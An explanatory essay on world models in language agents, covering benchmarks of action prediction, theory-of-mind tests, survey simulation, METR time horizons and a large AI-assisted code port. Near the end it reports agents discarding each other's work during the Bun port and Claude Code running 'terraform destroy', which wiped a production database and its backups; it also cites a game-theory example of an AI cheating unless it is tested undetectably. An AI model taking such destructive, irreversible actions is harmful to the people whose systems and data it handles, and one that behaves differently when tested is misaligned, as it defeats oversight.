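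The system judged correctly whether an action was possible in 81.5 per cent of 200 cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Human raters found 77 per cent of the predicted preconditions and 70 per cent of the predicted effects reasonable, but only 63 per cent of the complete transitions. Each of these three percentages is based on 30 examples, so the differences between them may be due to chance. Xie and colleagues noticed in early trials that GPT-4 contained knowledge of the preconditions and effects of actions but did not necessarily use it when writing plans.

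### Pretraining and practice

In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) points out that what a model learns about actions from a text depends on which part it has to predict. "Ana turned on the tap, and the cup filled with water" gives practice in predicting an effect from an action, while "The cup was full because Ana had turned on the tap" gives practice in inferring an action from its effect. Zhu adds that training on interaction can strengthen what a model learns from text.

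Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, measured how much such training improves predictions. They asked seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to predict the next response in five text environments, first with instructions alone and then with three examples. They also trained two small models on recorded interactions. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. The table shows the best score achieved by prompting in each environment and the score of one trained model, Qwen2.5-7B.

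| Environment | Best without examples | Best with three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science tasks) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (responses from software tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

GPT-5's score on the science tasks rose from 13 to 49 per cent when it was given three examples. Three examples can't teach much science, so GPT-5 must have lost many points earlier by wording its answers differently from the reference answers. To avoid rewarding exact wording, *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trains models to predict the meaning of the next state and lets them leave out details such as an object's ID number.

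Li and colleagues started from the base versions of their two small models, so these results do not depend on earlier training as an assistant. On the household tasks, training on recorded attempts brought a 7-billion-parameter model close to perfect accuracy, and the model still worked with room layouts and room types that were not in its training data. But the training set was large, with 40,000 attempts for each of the first three environments, although accuracy there levelled off at about 20,000. To find out how much pretraining contributed, researchers would have to give the same training to a network that had not been pretrained.

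The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) calls the large gap between prompted and specially trained models one of the field's most consistent findings. Developers have responded with much more training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes two models trained on more than ten million recorded interactions with web pages, terminals, Android phones and other software. The team first continued pretraining on the recordings, then used worked examples and finally reinforcement learning. It reports that, on its own benchmark, the models predict these environments better than existing frontier models do.

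This project is hard to classify as either pretraining or later training, since its first stage is ordinary text prediction on unusual text. A defender of the claim can say that predicting text was enough once the text contained enough actions and results. A critic can reply that the knowledge was missing from ordinary writing and came from recordings made for the purpose. The critic has the better case about the pretrained models used in these studies, but some of what those models lacked, such as the exact output of a particular program, was never common knowledge.

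### When the model runs on its own predictions

High accuracy at each step makes long simulations much more practical. If errors at each step are independent, a model with 77 per cent accuracy has a 7 per cent chance of getting ten steps right. A model with 99.87 per cent accuracy, the unrounded score for household tasks, has a 99 per cent chance of getting ten steps right and an 88 per cent chance of getting a hundred right.

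Li and colleagues tested long runs by letting an agent do a task inside the simulated world, then repeating the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these repeated actions by the agent's usual success rate in the real environment. Averaged over seven agents, the ratio for the trained Qwen model was 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science and 0.92 for text adventures, but 0.67 for shopping.

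GPT-4o succeeded at 29.4 per cent of the shopping tasks in the real environment, but only 16.5 per cent when it repeated actions chosen in the simulation, a ratio of 0.56. The simulator couldn't predict which products a search would return, because that depended on the shop's stock, which general knowledge doesn't cover. When Li and colleagues started the simulation with real search results, the ratio rose to nearly 1.

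The ratio is a lenient measure, because a plan can succeed even if the simulator got several details wrong. Other studies found a steeper decline. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models for operating computers identified next states well but got worse quickly over full procedures, and proposes retrieving tutorials to help them. In *Imagine to Act* (2026), a model that generates pictures of app screens scored 70.7 for quality after one step and 48.8 after ten.

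*CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) is a stricter test that uses small software services, such as a bank ledger and a shopping cart. The model receives a service's code, a history of calls and responses, and a change to the code or stored data. It must predict the responses to 40 further calls. The correct responses come from running the changed service.

In one scenario, a service counts the amounts requested and rejects requests that exceed a limit. An edit makes it reject any request for an amount of 1. A customer requests 1 and then 3. Before the edit, the service would have accepted both requests and reported a count of 4 after the second. Now it rejects the first and reports a count of 3 after the second. The second response changes only because the first request was rejected, so predicting it requires deriving a ramification of the edit.

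Only six of the 40 responses in this scenario change, so Zhang scored changed responses separately. The table gives exact accuracy, in per cent, when the prompt showed the correct recent responses and when it showed the model's own earlier predictions instead.

| Predictor | All responses, correct history | Changed responses, correct history | All responses, own predictions | Changed responses, own predictions |
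|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 75.1 | 61.2 | 57.5 | 27.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 52.3 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.6 | 54.3 | 43.8 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.8 | 58.4 | 29.6 | 27.3 |
| Running the old service as if nothing had changed | 75.7 | 0 | 75.7 | 0 |

Ignoring the change gave a better overall score than using any of the models. When given the correct history, the models found more than half of the changed responses but got between 20 and 37 per cent of the unchanged ones wrong. Without the correct history, they typically made their first mistake by the third call, and only DeepSeek predicted any scenarios perfectly, with three out of 255.

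Those three scenarios are still far more than we would expect if errors were independent. At 57.5 per cent accuracy per call, the chance of 40 correct responses in a row would be about one in four billion. Errors evidently cluster in some scenarios, and one wrong response does not always make the later ones wrong. However, errors did accumulate, since DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 67 per cent over the first ten calls to 54 per cent over the last twenty.

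These results probably understate what the best current models can do. Zhang ran the three open-weight models with reasoning switched off, and the scoring program could not read about 14 per cent of Claude's answers. In a separate comparison, reasoning raised DeepSeek's accuracy on changed responses from 62 to 81 per cent when it had the correct history. When the prompt contained no earlier responses to the new calls, reasoning raised accuracy only from 25 to 35 per cent, so keeping track of the state remained difficult.

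### Letting code copy the rest

A program can do part of this work for the model. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a language model receives a text description of the state and a whole sequence of planned actions. In a single answer, it lists the changes that each action causes. Ordinary code then applies the changes in order and copies every other fact forward, much like McDermott's "sleeping dog" strategy. The model doesn't receive its own predicted states as new input.

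After training, this method gave the best average results over long sequences in three text environments. At ten steps, it beat the strongest method working directly from the history by 12.3 per cent on science tasks and 9.3 per cent on CEO-Bench. On a set of text adventures, it reduced error by nearly 30 per cent. The researchers also inserted a false fact into the initial state. A simulator that fed each predicted state back in carried the error forward, but with this method the error's effect faded.

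They then varied the planned actions to see whether the predictions changed accordingly. Only their own model's predictions changed in the right way to a statistically significant degree. The comparison models may have been predicting what usually happens next, whatever the agent does. Such a model could score well on recorded sequences and still be useless for choosing between actions.

### Choosing actions with the predictions

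A more accurate simulator does not always lead to better decisions. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which the likelihood a model gave to real next states did not necessarily correlate with how well an agent performed using that model. For example, a model can achieve high accuracy by predicting a shop's menus and adverts perfectly, yet fail to predict which item will be in the basket, which is what the agent needs to know. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) therefore trains models to make the result of one action distinguishable from the results of its alternatives.

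A planner can also worsen the effect of a simulator's errors by selecting actions that the simulator wrongly predicts will succeed. Suppose an agent considers ten actions, none of which would work, and the simulator wrongly predicts success for each with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one action looks successful, in which case the agent will choose one that does. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have called this "hallucinating value".

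Predictions have nevertheless helped some agents. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that WebDreamer, an agent that describes the likely result of each browser action before choosing one, did substantially better than agents that did not look ahead. Wu and colleagues used a similar method, in which one model proposed actions, their trained model predicted the results, and another model scored them. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the predicted page changes from 49.9 to 65.1 on a scale of 100, but the agent's success rate rose only from 12.1 to 14.3 per cent. They did not report the agent's success rate without a predictive model.

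Li and colleagues used their simulator only before checkout in the online shop, where a mistake could not be undone. The agent simulated the purchase and went ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to four checks per task, success rates rose for all seven agents, including from 61 to 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 18 to 27 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. More checks did not reliably help. Training on recorded attempts had also taught the simulator to predict whether a purchase would count as a success, so the gain may come more from that ability than from predicting the next page.

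In *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026), two of the methods for planning with a simulator often did worse than using no simulator. The paper's own method improves its predictions by learning from past mistakes, and it can withhold a prediction when confidence is low. In one comparison on household tasks, an agent succeeded 26.1 per cent of the time without a simulator, 24.6 per cent when it saw every prediction, and 27.6 per cent when it saw only the confident ones. These percentages are consistent with a test of 134 tasks, in which case each of the other two results differs from the result without a simulator by two tasks. Withholding uncertain predictions helped or made no difference in all eight settings tested, which is better evidence than any single comparison.

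## Using a model to predict people and other agents

To predict what a person will do, a simulator must track both the state of the world and the person's beliefs about it, which may be wrong. Inertia applies to each separately, so an action nobody sees can change the world while leaving everyone's beliefs as they were.

### Where Maxi will look

Psychologists use false-belief stories to test theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. In the classic story, which *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) gives in full, a boy called Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and he goes out to play. His mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. When Maxi comes home, he should look in the blue cupboard, because nothing has changed his belief that the chocolate is there.

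Michal Kosinski reported in 2024 that GPT models solve standard false-belief tasks about as often as young children do, and argued that this ability emerged from learning to predict language. Critics replied that a model can often pass without it. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) lists three shortcuts that Tomer Ullman's earlier critique exposed: relying on what the story mentioned last, copying from the text, and recognising a familiar type of story. For example, if Maxi watches through the window while his mother moves the chocolate from the blue cupboard to the green one, he should look in the green cupboard, but a model that has only learned the usual story would still answer "blue". According to *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), studies commonly find that models respond to what a character believes, but less reliably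 than people do, and that small changes to the story disrupt their answers.

### "I believe" and "Mary believes"

The chocolate could be in either cupboard, so a model's general knowledge doesn't favour one answer. A belief is harder to keep separate from a model's own knowledge when that knowledge contradicts it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested this with KaBLE, which has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. The paper's first version covered 15 models, and the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covered 24.

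Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) gives an example from James Zou, who co-led the study. A user says he believes that people use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The correct answer is 10 per cent, but the model replies that this figure is a myth.

The table shows averages from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). The newer models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

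| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Reduction when a belief is false, "I believe that…" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Reduction when a belief is false, "Mary believes that…" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Zou concludes that models lack a complete or consistent picture of the user, but the last row suggests a narrower explanation. Newer models acknowledged Mary's false beliefs almost as often as her true ones, so they could keep a belief separate from the facts. When the user held the false belief, they tended to correct it instead of answering the question. This habit may come from developers training assistants to be accurate. It would still be a serious fault in an assistant that has to plan around what its user believes, and Zou says that reasoning models have it too.

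### Mary and the mouldy crisps

Acknowledging a belief is only half of prediction, since the model also has to work out what the person will do because of it. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, wrote three questions for each of 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one story, a tube of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The questions are:

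1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
3. Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable?

Language models generated 3,600 stories set in shops, hospitals, offices and other everyday places, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", which might give a model a clue that beliefs matter. The table gives accuracy for some of the 21 models tested. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

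| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 63.0% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

All seven models almost always identified what the person knew, but they were much worse at predicting behaviour. Scores as low as 10 per cent on the third question are too low to come from guessing, so the models apparently judged Mary by facts she didn't have. GPT-5, the newest model in the table, predicted behaviour no better than GPT-4, while two earlier reasoning models did better.

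Asking for written reasoning didn't reliably help. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and alert animal control. When told to think step by step, it gave the same answer, because its reasoning assumed that the neighbour knew or suspected that the snake was there.

Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question helped much more. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 67 to 97 per cent on behaviour and from 25 to 84 per cent on judgement. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50 to 83 per cent on behaviour and from 15 to 42 per cent on judgement. These gains, like the results on unstated conditions, fit the critics' prediction that models often fail to use facts they can state.

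Pretraining may contribute to the error. A writer who mentions mould in a tube of crisps usually intends someone to find it, so "Mary reports the mould" could be a good prediction about a story even if a real shopper would be unlikely to do so. Gu and colleagues also found that performance depended heavily on the setting. Models predicted behaviour well in stories about misleading information from healthcare providers, perhaps because developers had trained them to be alert to medical risks. A high score in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict people's behaviour in another.

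### From actions back to beliefs

These tests count an answer as correct if it matches human judgement. But a language model could have a consistent theory of how people behave that differs from ours. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by comparing a language model's answers with each other. The test treats a theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. The same causal model should predict actions from beliefs and desires, and infer beliefs and desires from actions.

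Their test world is small enough to enumerate. A man called Jason stands beside a closed box, and there is a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both, which gives nine possible states of the world. Jason may be wrong about the contents, so there are also nine possible sets of beliefs. He likes both fruits or dislikes one of them, which gives three sets of desires. The test then has three steps:

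1. For all 9 × 9 × 3 = 243 combinations, ask the model which container Jason will open, and record the probability it gives to each.
2. Use Bayes' rule to calculate what the model should infer about Jason's mind from each action, given those probabilities.
3. Ask the model directly what Jason believes or wants, given his action, and compare its answer with the calculation.

For desires, the calculation is

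P(D | A, B, S) ∝ P(A | B, D, S) × P(D)

where D stands for Jason's desires, A for his action, B for his beliefs and S for the state of the world. Suppose Jason believes that the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges. Suppose also that the model gives him a probability of 0.1 of walking to the basket if he likes both fruits, 0.05 if he dislikes oranges and 0.95 if he dislikes apples. If he does walk to the basket, and the three sets of desires were equally likely beforehand, the probability that he dislikes apples should be 0.95 / 1.10, or 0.86. A model that answers 0.3 when asked directly is inconsistent, whatever people would say about Jason.

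GPT-4o's action predictions, like human judgements, agreed best with a rule that combines beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. Its inferences from actions back to beliefs and desires did not match these predictions. The researchers repeated the test in an equivalent scenario, where film genres replace the fruit and a festival visitor chooses between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the shorter first version of the study, reports that the correlation between the calculated and direct answers in this scenario was 0.57 for desires but only 0.03 for beliefs.

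GPT-4o also gave different answers in the two worlds, although they have the same logical structure. The correlation between its answers in one world and the other was 0.48 for predicted actions, 0.78 for inferred beliefs, and 0.18 for inferred desires.

Muchovej and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that GPT-4o's action predictions are unrelated to its inferences about mental states. In a more lenient test, they counted an inference as consistent if the inferred beliefs or desires would lead the model to predict the action that Jason took. In the film world, 81 to 89 per cent of cases passed. Guesses that ignored the action would pass half the time, since the test covers both actions equally. The stricter test may also exaggerate the inconsistency, because little can be inferred about Jason's beliefs and desires from his opening the box. By the human rule, he walks to the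 basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does, which is true of only 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires.

The results come from one model, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered without first reasoning in writing. They show that good predictions of behaviour need not come from one general theory, but they provide little evidence about current reasoning models. The method also requires a model's token probabilities, which some developers don't make available.

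An alternative is to write the theory down and use the language model only as a translator. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) showed people a player searching boxes for keys in a maze and asked them to rate sentences about what the player believed. In their system, a small language model turns each sentence into a formula about probabilities, in which "believes" means a probability of at least 0.75, "might" at least 0.2 and "must" at least 0.95. They fitted these values to people's ratings. A separate program considers every combination of goals and starting beliefs in its list and works out which ones make the player's moves likely.

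If the player walks past box 2 to look in box 1, the program raises the probability that the player thinks the key is more likely to be in box 1. The system's ratings correlated highly with people's, while those of GPT-4o and Gemini Pro did not. This supports Wong and colleagues' proposal that a language model should supply the parts and an explicit program should combine them. But the researchers had to specify the maze, the possible goals and how a rational player moves, and nobody can fully specify these things for an everyday setting such as a supermarket.

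### Simulating survey respondents

Social scientists have tried to predict people without such a specification. In 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon samples", in which a language model answers survey questions as a person of a given age, gender, political leaning and so on. Such a description leaves most of the person's beliefs open, so it fits many people in Andreas's population of authors who disagree with each other.

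An interview narrows this down. With several co-authors, Park and Bernstein (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, created a simulation of each of more than 1,000 people in the United States, using transcripts of long interviews. The participants also completed surveys and behavioural experiments, and did so again two weeks later. The second round matters because people don't always give the same answer twice. It provides the human baseline in the accuracy measure:

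normalised accuracy = share of answers the simulation predicts / share of answers the person repeats

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that simulations based on two-hour interviews with 1,052 people reached a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Simulations given only demographic information reached about 70 per cent. Normalised accuracy is the share of a participant's answers that the simulation predicts, divided by the share she repeats after two weeks. If she repeats 80 per cent and the simulation predicts 68 per cent, its normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85 per cent.

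The 15-point difference shows that a transcript can specify much of what a person thinks without anyone turning it into a list of propositions, and that age and background alone aren't enough for a model to predict a person's views. But the 85 per cent figure is not the share of predictions that were right. The participants were also a quota sample, not a random one, so the result may not hold equally well for the whole population. *Identity from the Outside* points out that matching recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks doesn't show that a simulation would behave like the person in a conversation or over a long period.

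Predicting a population differs from predicting one person, because errors about individuals can cancel out or all point the same way. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) cites studies in which prompted models distorted the distribution of opinions and exaggerated the effects of experiments. Further training on people's actual responses can reduce such problems. The paper reports that SOCRATES, a model trained on individual responses to experiments, matched the distribution of answers in new studies 26 per cent better than the model it was built from.

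The European paper also tested its own system on opinion surveys. The system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 76.8 to 82.9 per cent for the comparison methods. Predicting no difference would score 50 per cent. About 6 per cent of simulated respondents would have to change their answer for the system's distribution of answers to match the real one, almost exactly the same share as for two of the comparison methods. The questions came from families of surveys that the system had seen in training, so these figures don't show how well it would do on unfamiliar topics.

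### The simulator and its characters

When a model answers as a 60-year-old farmer, it is easy to confuse the model with the farmer. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), distinguish the simulator, which is the language model, from the characters it plays. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object and answers the player's questions. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the chatbot names something that fits its answers. If the player generates that last reply again, the chatbot may name something else, because the simulator never settled on one object, although the character claimed to have one in mind.

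The simulated farmer's stated beliefs belong to the character, like those of Andreas's authors, and can vary between runs. A researcher who wants to know what the real farmer thinks should therefore look at many runs, and must still compare them with the real farmer. The simulator may also contain accurate knowledge that the farmer would lack, and such knowledge can easily influence what a character does, as in the example of Mary's mouldy crisps.

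A model can play a convincing character and still predict a real person's behavior poorly. *Generative Agents* (2023) evaluated its simulated residents of Smallville by having 100 people compare how believable different answers were for the same resident. The answers came from different versions of the program and from a human writer. The evaluation couldn't measure accuracy, because there were no real people to compare the residents with.

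### Who acts, and who sees it

*AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) argues that even perfectly accurate characters would not be enough to simulate a society. What people do together also depends on the rules, prices, platforms and information around them. A simulation of only agents messaging each other leaves these out or hides them in the prompts.

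Their formal description of a social simulation makes the missing parts explicit. It begins with a distribution over starting conditions, such as who exists, who knows whom and what each agent believes. Each round then has five steps:

1. A visibility rule determines what each agent observes.
2. A scheduler selects the agents that may act.
3. Each selected agent i chooses an action aᵢ ~ Pᵢ(· | oᵢ, mᵢ), where oᵢ is its observation and mᵢ its mental state.
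4. An update rule changes the agents' mental states.
5. A transition rule changes the environment and the network of relationships.

The language model is used mainly for the third step, but the other steps can also change the prediction. Suppose people hear a rumour that the water will be cut off tomorrow. Ana will buy bottled water whatever happens, Ben will buy it if he has seen one neighbour do so, and Carla will if she has seen two. Each of them makes one decision today. If they decide in the order Ana, Ben, Carla, all three buy water. If they decide in the opposite order, or all at once, only Ana does. If nobody can see what the others buy, only Ana buys water, whatever the order. Each person follows the same rule in every version, so better models of Ana, Ben and Carla would not help a researcher choose between these predictions.

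The starting conditions raise a similar problem. Many simulations introduce a new policy by describing it in the agents' prompts. Li and Tao object that this confuses information being available with people being aware of it. If a government publishes a rule on its website, most people may not hear of it for weeks, so telling every agent at once builds part of the result into the simulation. The number of agents also matters. HiSim, one system they describe, samples 1,000 social media users for each movement it studies, but uses a language model for only 300 of them. In a group that small, one unusually influential person can change the outcome.

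Li and Tao consider two objections. Some researchers think the main obstacle is the accuracy of individual agents, and that realistic societies will follow once the agents are realistic enough. The bottled water example is a good reason to doubt this. Others worry that explicit rules will make simulations as rigid as older ones, and leave the language model only to write a story around a result the rules have already fixed. Li and Tao reply that leaving out the rules doesn't remove the assumptions, because the order of turns and the wording of the prompts then shape the result instead, without anyone checking them. This seems right, although their position paper does not measure how often such choices change a published result.

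They recommend varying one component at a time and checking whether the conclusion holds across different wordings and repeated runs. They also accept that a designer could train a world model to supply the transition rule, provided people can inspect its states. A pretrained model might therefore provide more of the specification, but somebody still has to decide what the simulation should include and compare it with a real society.

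### Predicting the agent itself

Whether another agent can predict what a language agent will do depends on what the predictor has access to. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse the case where the predictor can run the agent. In their example, Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI, which will either earn each side $25,000 or take everything. If she can't check the AI, she should refuse. If she can pay $7,000 to test it in a sandbox first, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times in six and the company has it cheat only 7 per cent of the time, which leaves her $16,250 better off on average. This assumes that the AI can't tell or react when it is being tested, and that the test reveals what it will do. The second assumption is doubtful for a language agent that chooses its actions partly by chance. Without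 a copy to run, a predictor may solve the task itself and assume the other agent will do the same. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on examples where half of those outputs were wrong. Given only the task and the names of the classes, the predictors were right more than 70 per cent of the time on several datasets, so they must have shared at least 40 per cent of the classifier's errors. Explanations of how the classifier worked improved their predictions only slightly. The gains were clearest on hard tasks, where solving the problem directly was a less reliable guide to what the classifier would do.

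## Agents observed on long tasks

The experiments on prediction gave a model a complete state and asked what would happen next. In real work, nobody lists the relevant facts or the things an action should leave unchanged. But an agent can look at the result of one action before it chooses the next, so it doesn't have to predict everything. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes such feedback in its definition of an agent. If the feedback is good enough, an agent may do well on long tasks even if its predictions are poor.

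### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures their "time horizon". The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time, and length here means how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent on over a hundred software tasks, six times each, and fits a logistic curve to the results. Such a curve has the form

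p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent has a one-hour horizon and β is 1, the curve gives it an 80 per cent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 per cent chance on a four-hour task. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

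*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. The values for recent models also depend more on the analysis than earlier values did. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modelling mistake lowered them by up to 20 per cent.

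These results are good evidence that agents can keep track of a changing situation, because an agent that forgot the state of its work would fail METR's typical long task. Such a task is like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

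It is less clear that the agents foresee the effects of their actions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in time horizon mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and tool use. An agent that writes faulty code can run it, read the error message and try again. The time horizon therefore measures prediction and recovery together, in post-trained models working inside software that gives them tools.

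METR's results also suggest that agents don't fail at long tasks mainly through random slips. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success in each attempt at every task, it would succeed in six attempts out of six on fewer than 2 per cent of the tasks. Some tasks evidently required something that GPT-5 consistently lacked or overlooked.

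METR's tasks avoid much of the relevance problem because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours without knowing the project's history. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### Half a million lines of code

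Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in the programming language Zig, and in May 2026 he used Claude agents to translate its 535,496 lines into another language, Rust (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). The translation took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computation. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

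He has a conflict of interest, since Anthropic, which develops Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. But Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the version number of a then-unreleased Bun in his copy of Claude Code.

A translation like this should change the language and leave the program's behaviour as it was. It resembles one enormous action with an almost endless list of things that must stay the same. The work had four main stages:

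1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns. Agents wrote the results into a guide, along with a table of how long each piece of data stays in use.
2. Agents translated all 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the new code, two looked for faults and another made corrections. None of the code worked at this point.
3. The Rust compiler, which turns code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors. Up to 64 agents worked through the list.
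4. Agents ran Bun's existing tests and fixed the failures until every test passed on six platforms.

On Linux, the tests make nearly 1.4 million checks. Each check covers something that Bun must still do, so together they are the closest thing in this project to a list of frame axioms. Bun had many of them before the translation began. Agents run the checks to find out whether something has changed, whereas a logical planner uses a frame axiom to deduce, without looking, that a door is still open.

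This difference also makes it easier for the agents to find the relevant facts. Unlike Dennett's R2D1, they don't have to go through every irrelevant fact in order to ignore it. A computer can run a million checks, and the agents need to look only at the failures. When the full test suite first ran on Bun's servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. At each point, the failures showed which facts mattered, so the agents didn't have to work that out themselves.

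The Rust compiler similarly rejected many mistakes in handling memory, but it missed others. In one case, the new code called a library to close a connection between two programs, then released the memory that the connection used. The library finishes closing such a connection slightly later, so it would have used memory that had already been released. A reviewing agent that had seen only the changed lines, and had been told to assume they were wrong, caught the mistake. The writing and reviewing agents both ran on Claude, so Claude could recognise this indirect effect when looking for faults but had overlooked it while writing the code.

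### What the checks missed

The finished translation passed every test but still introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one check in the Zig code also added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh web pages during development. The agents translated the check almost word for word, but Rust removes this kind of check from the version that users receive, so Bun stopped adding the file and some pages no longer refreshed properly. No test covered this case. People who write tests may miss a case, just as a designer who writes frame axioms by hand may forget one.

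Agents also interfered with each other. About two minutes into the main translation, one ran a command that set aside all unfinished changes in a folder where other agents were also working. Another brought the changes back, and then a third command discarded unfinished work. Sumner stopped this by banning any version-control command that did more than save a specific file. He needed an explicit rule about what agents must leave alone, although a model trained on so much programming text had surely read what these commands do.

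The port is strong evidence for the weakest version of the claim about pretraining, because nobody had to write down how Zig and Rust work. It is also evidence that agents can apply such knowledge reliably over a long project, but only with help. The agents had a working original to copy, a compiler, an unusually thorough set of tests with a million checks, reviewers, and an engineer who watched them and changed their instructions. Most jobs don't come with that many ready-made checks.

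Checks matter on long tasks because they stop errors from accumulating. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake at each step, but checks let it find and repair 95 per cent of its mistakes immediately. Its chance of finishing a hundred steps without an uncorrected mistake rises from 37 to 95 per cent, although its predictions are no better. This assumes that the agent can undo those mistakes.

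### The wrong state file

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Alexey Grigorev describes a mistake he couldn't undo himself. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He managed his AWS resources with Terraform, a program that creates and removes them automatically. Terraform lists the resources it manages in a state file, which is in effect its belief state.

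Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began creating everything again. He saw a long list of new resources, stopped the process and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. While Claude was doing this, he fetched the old state file so that Claude could compare the two sets of resources.

Claude replaced the current state file with the old one. Later it had trouble deleting the remaining duplicates individually and said it would use the command "terraform destroy", because Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it continue. But the command deletes everything listed in the state file, which now described the real course platform he ran. It deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the automatic backups. Amazon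 found a remaining copy and restored it a day later.

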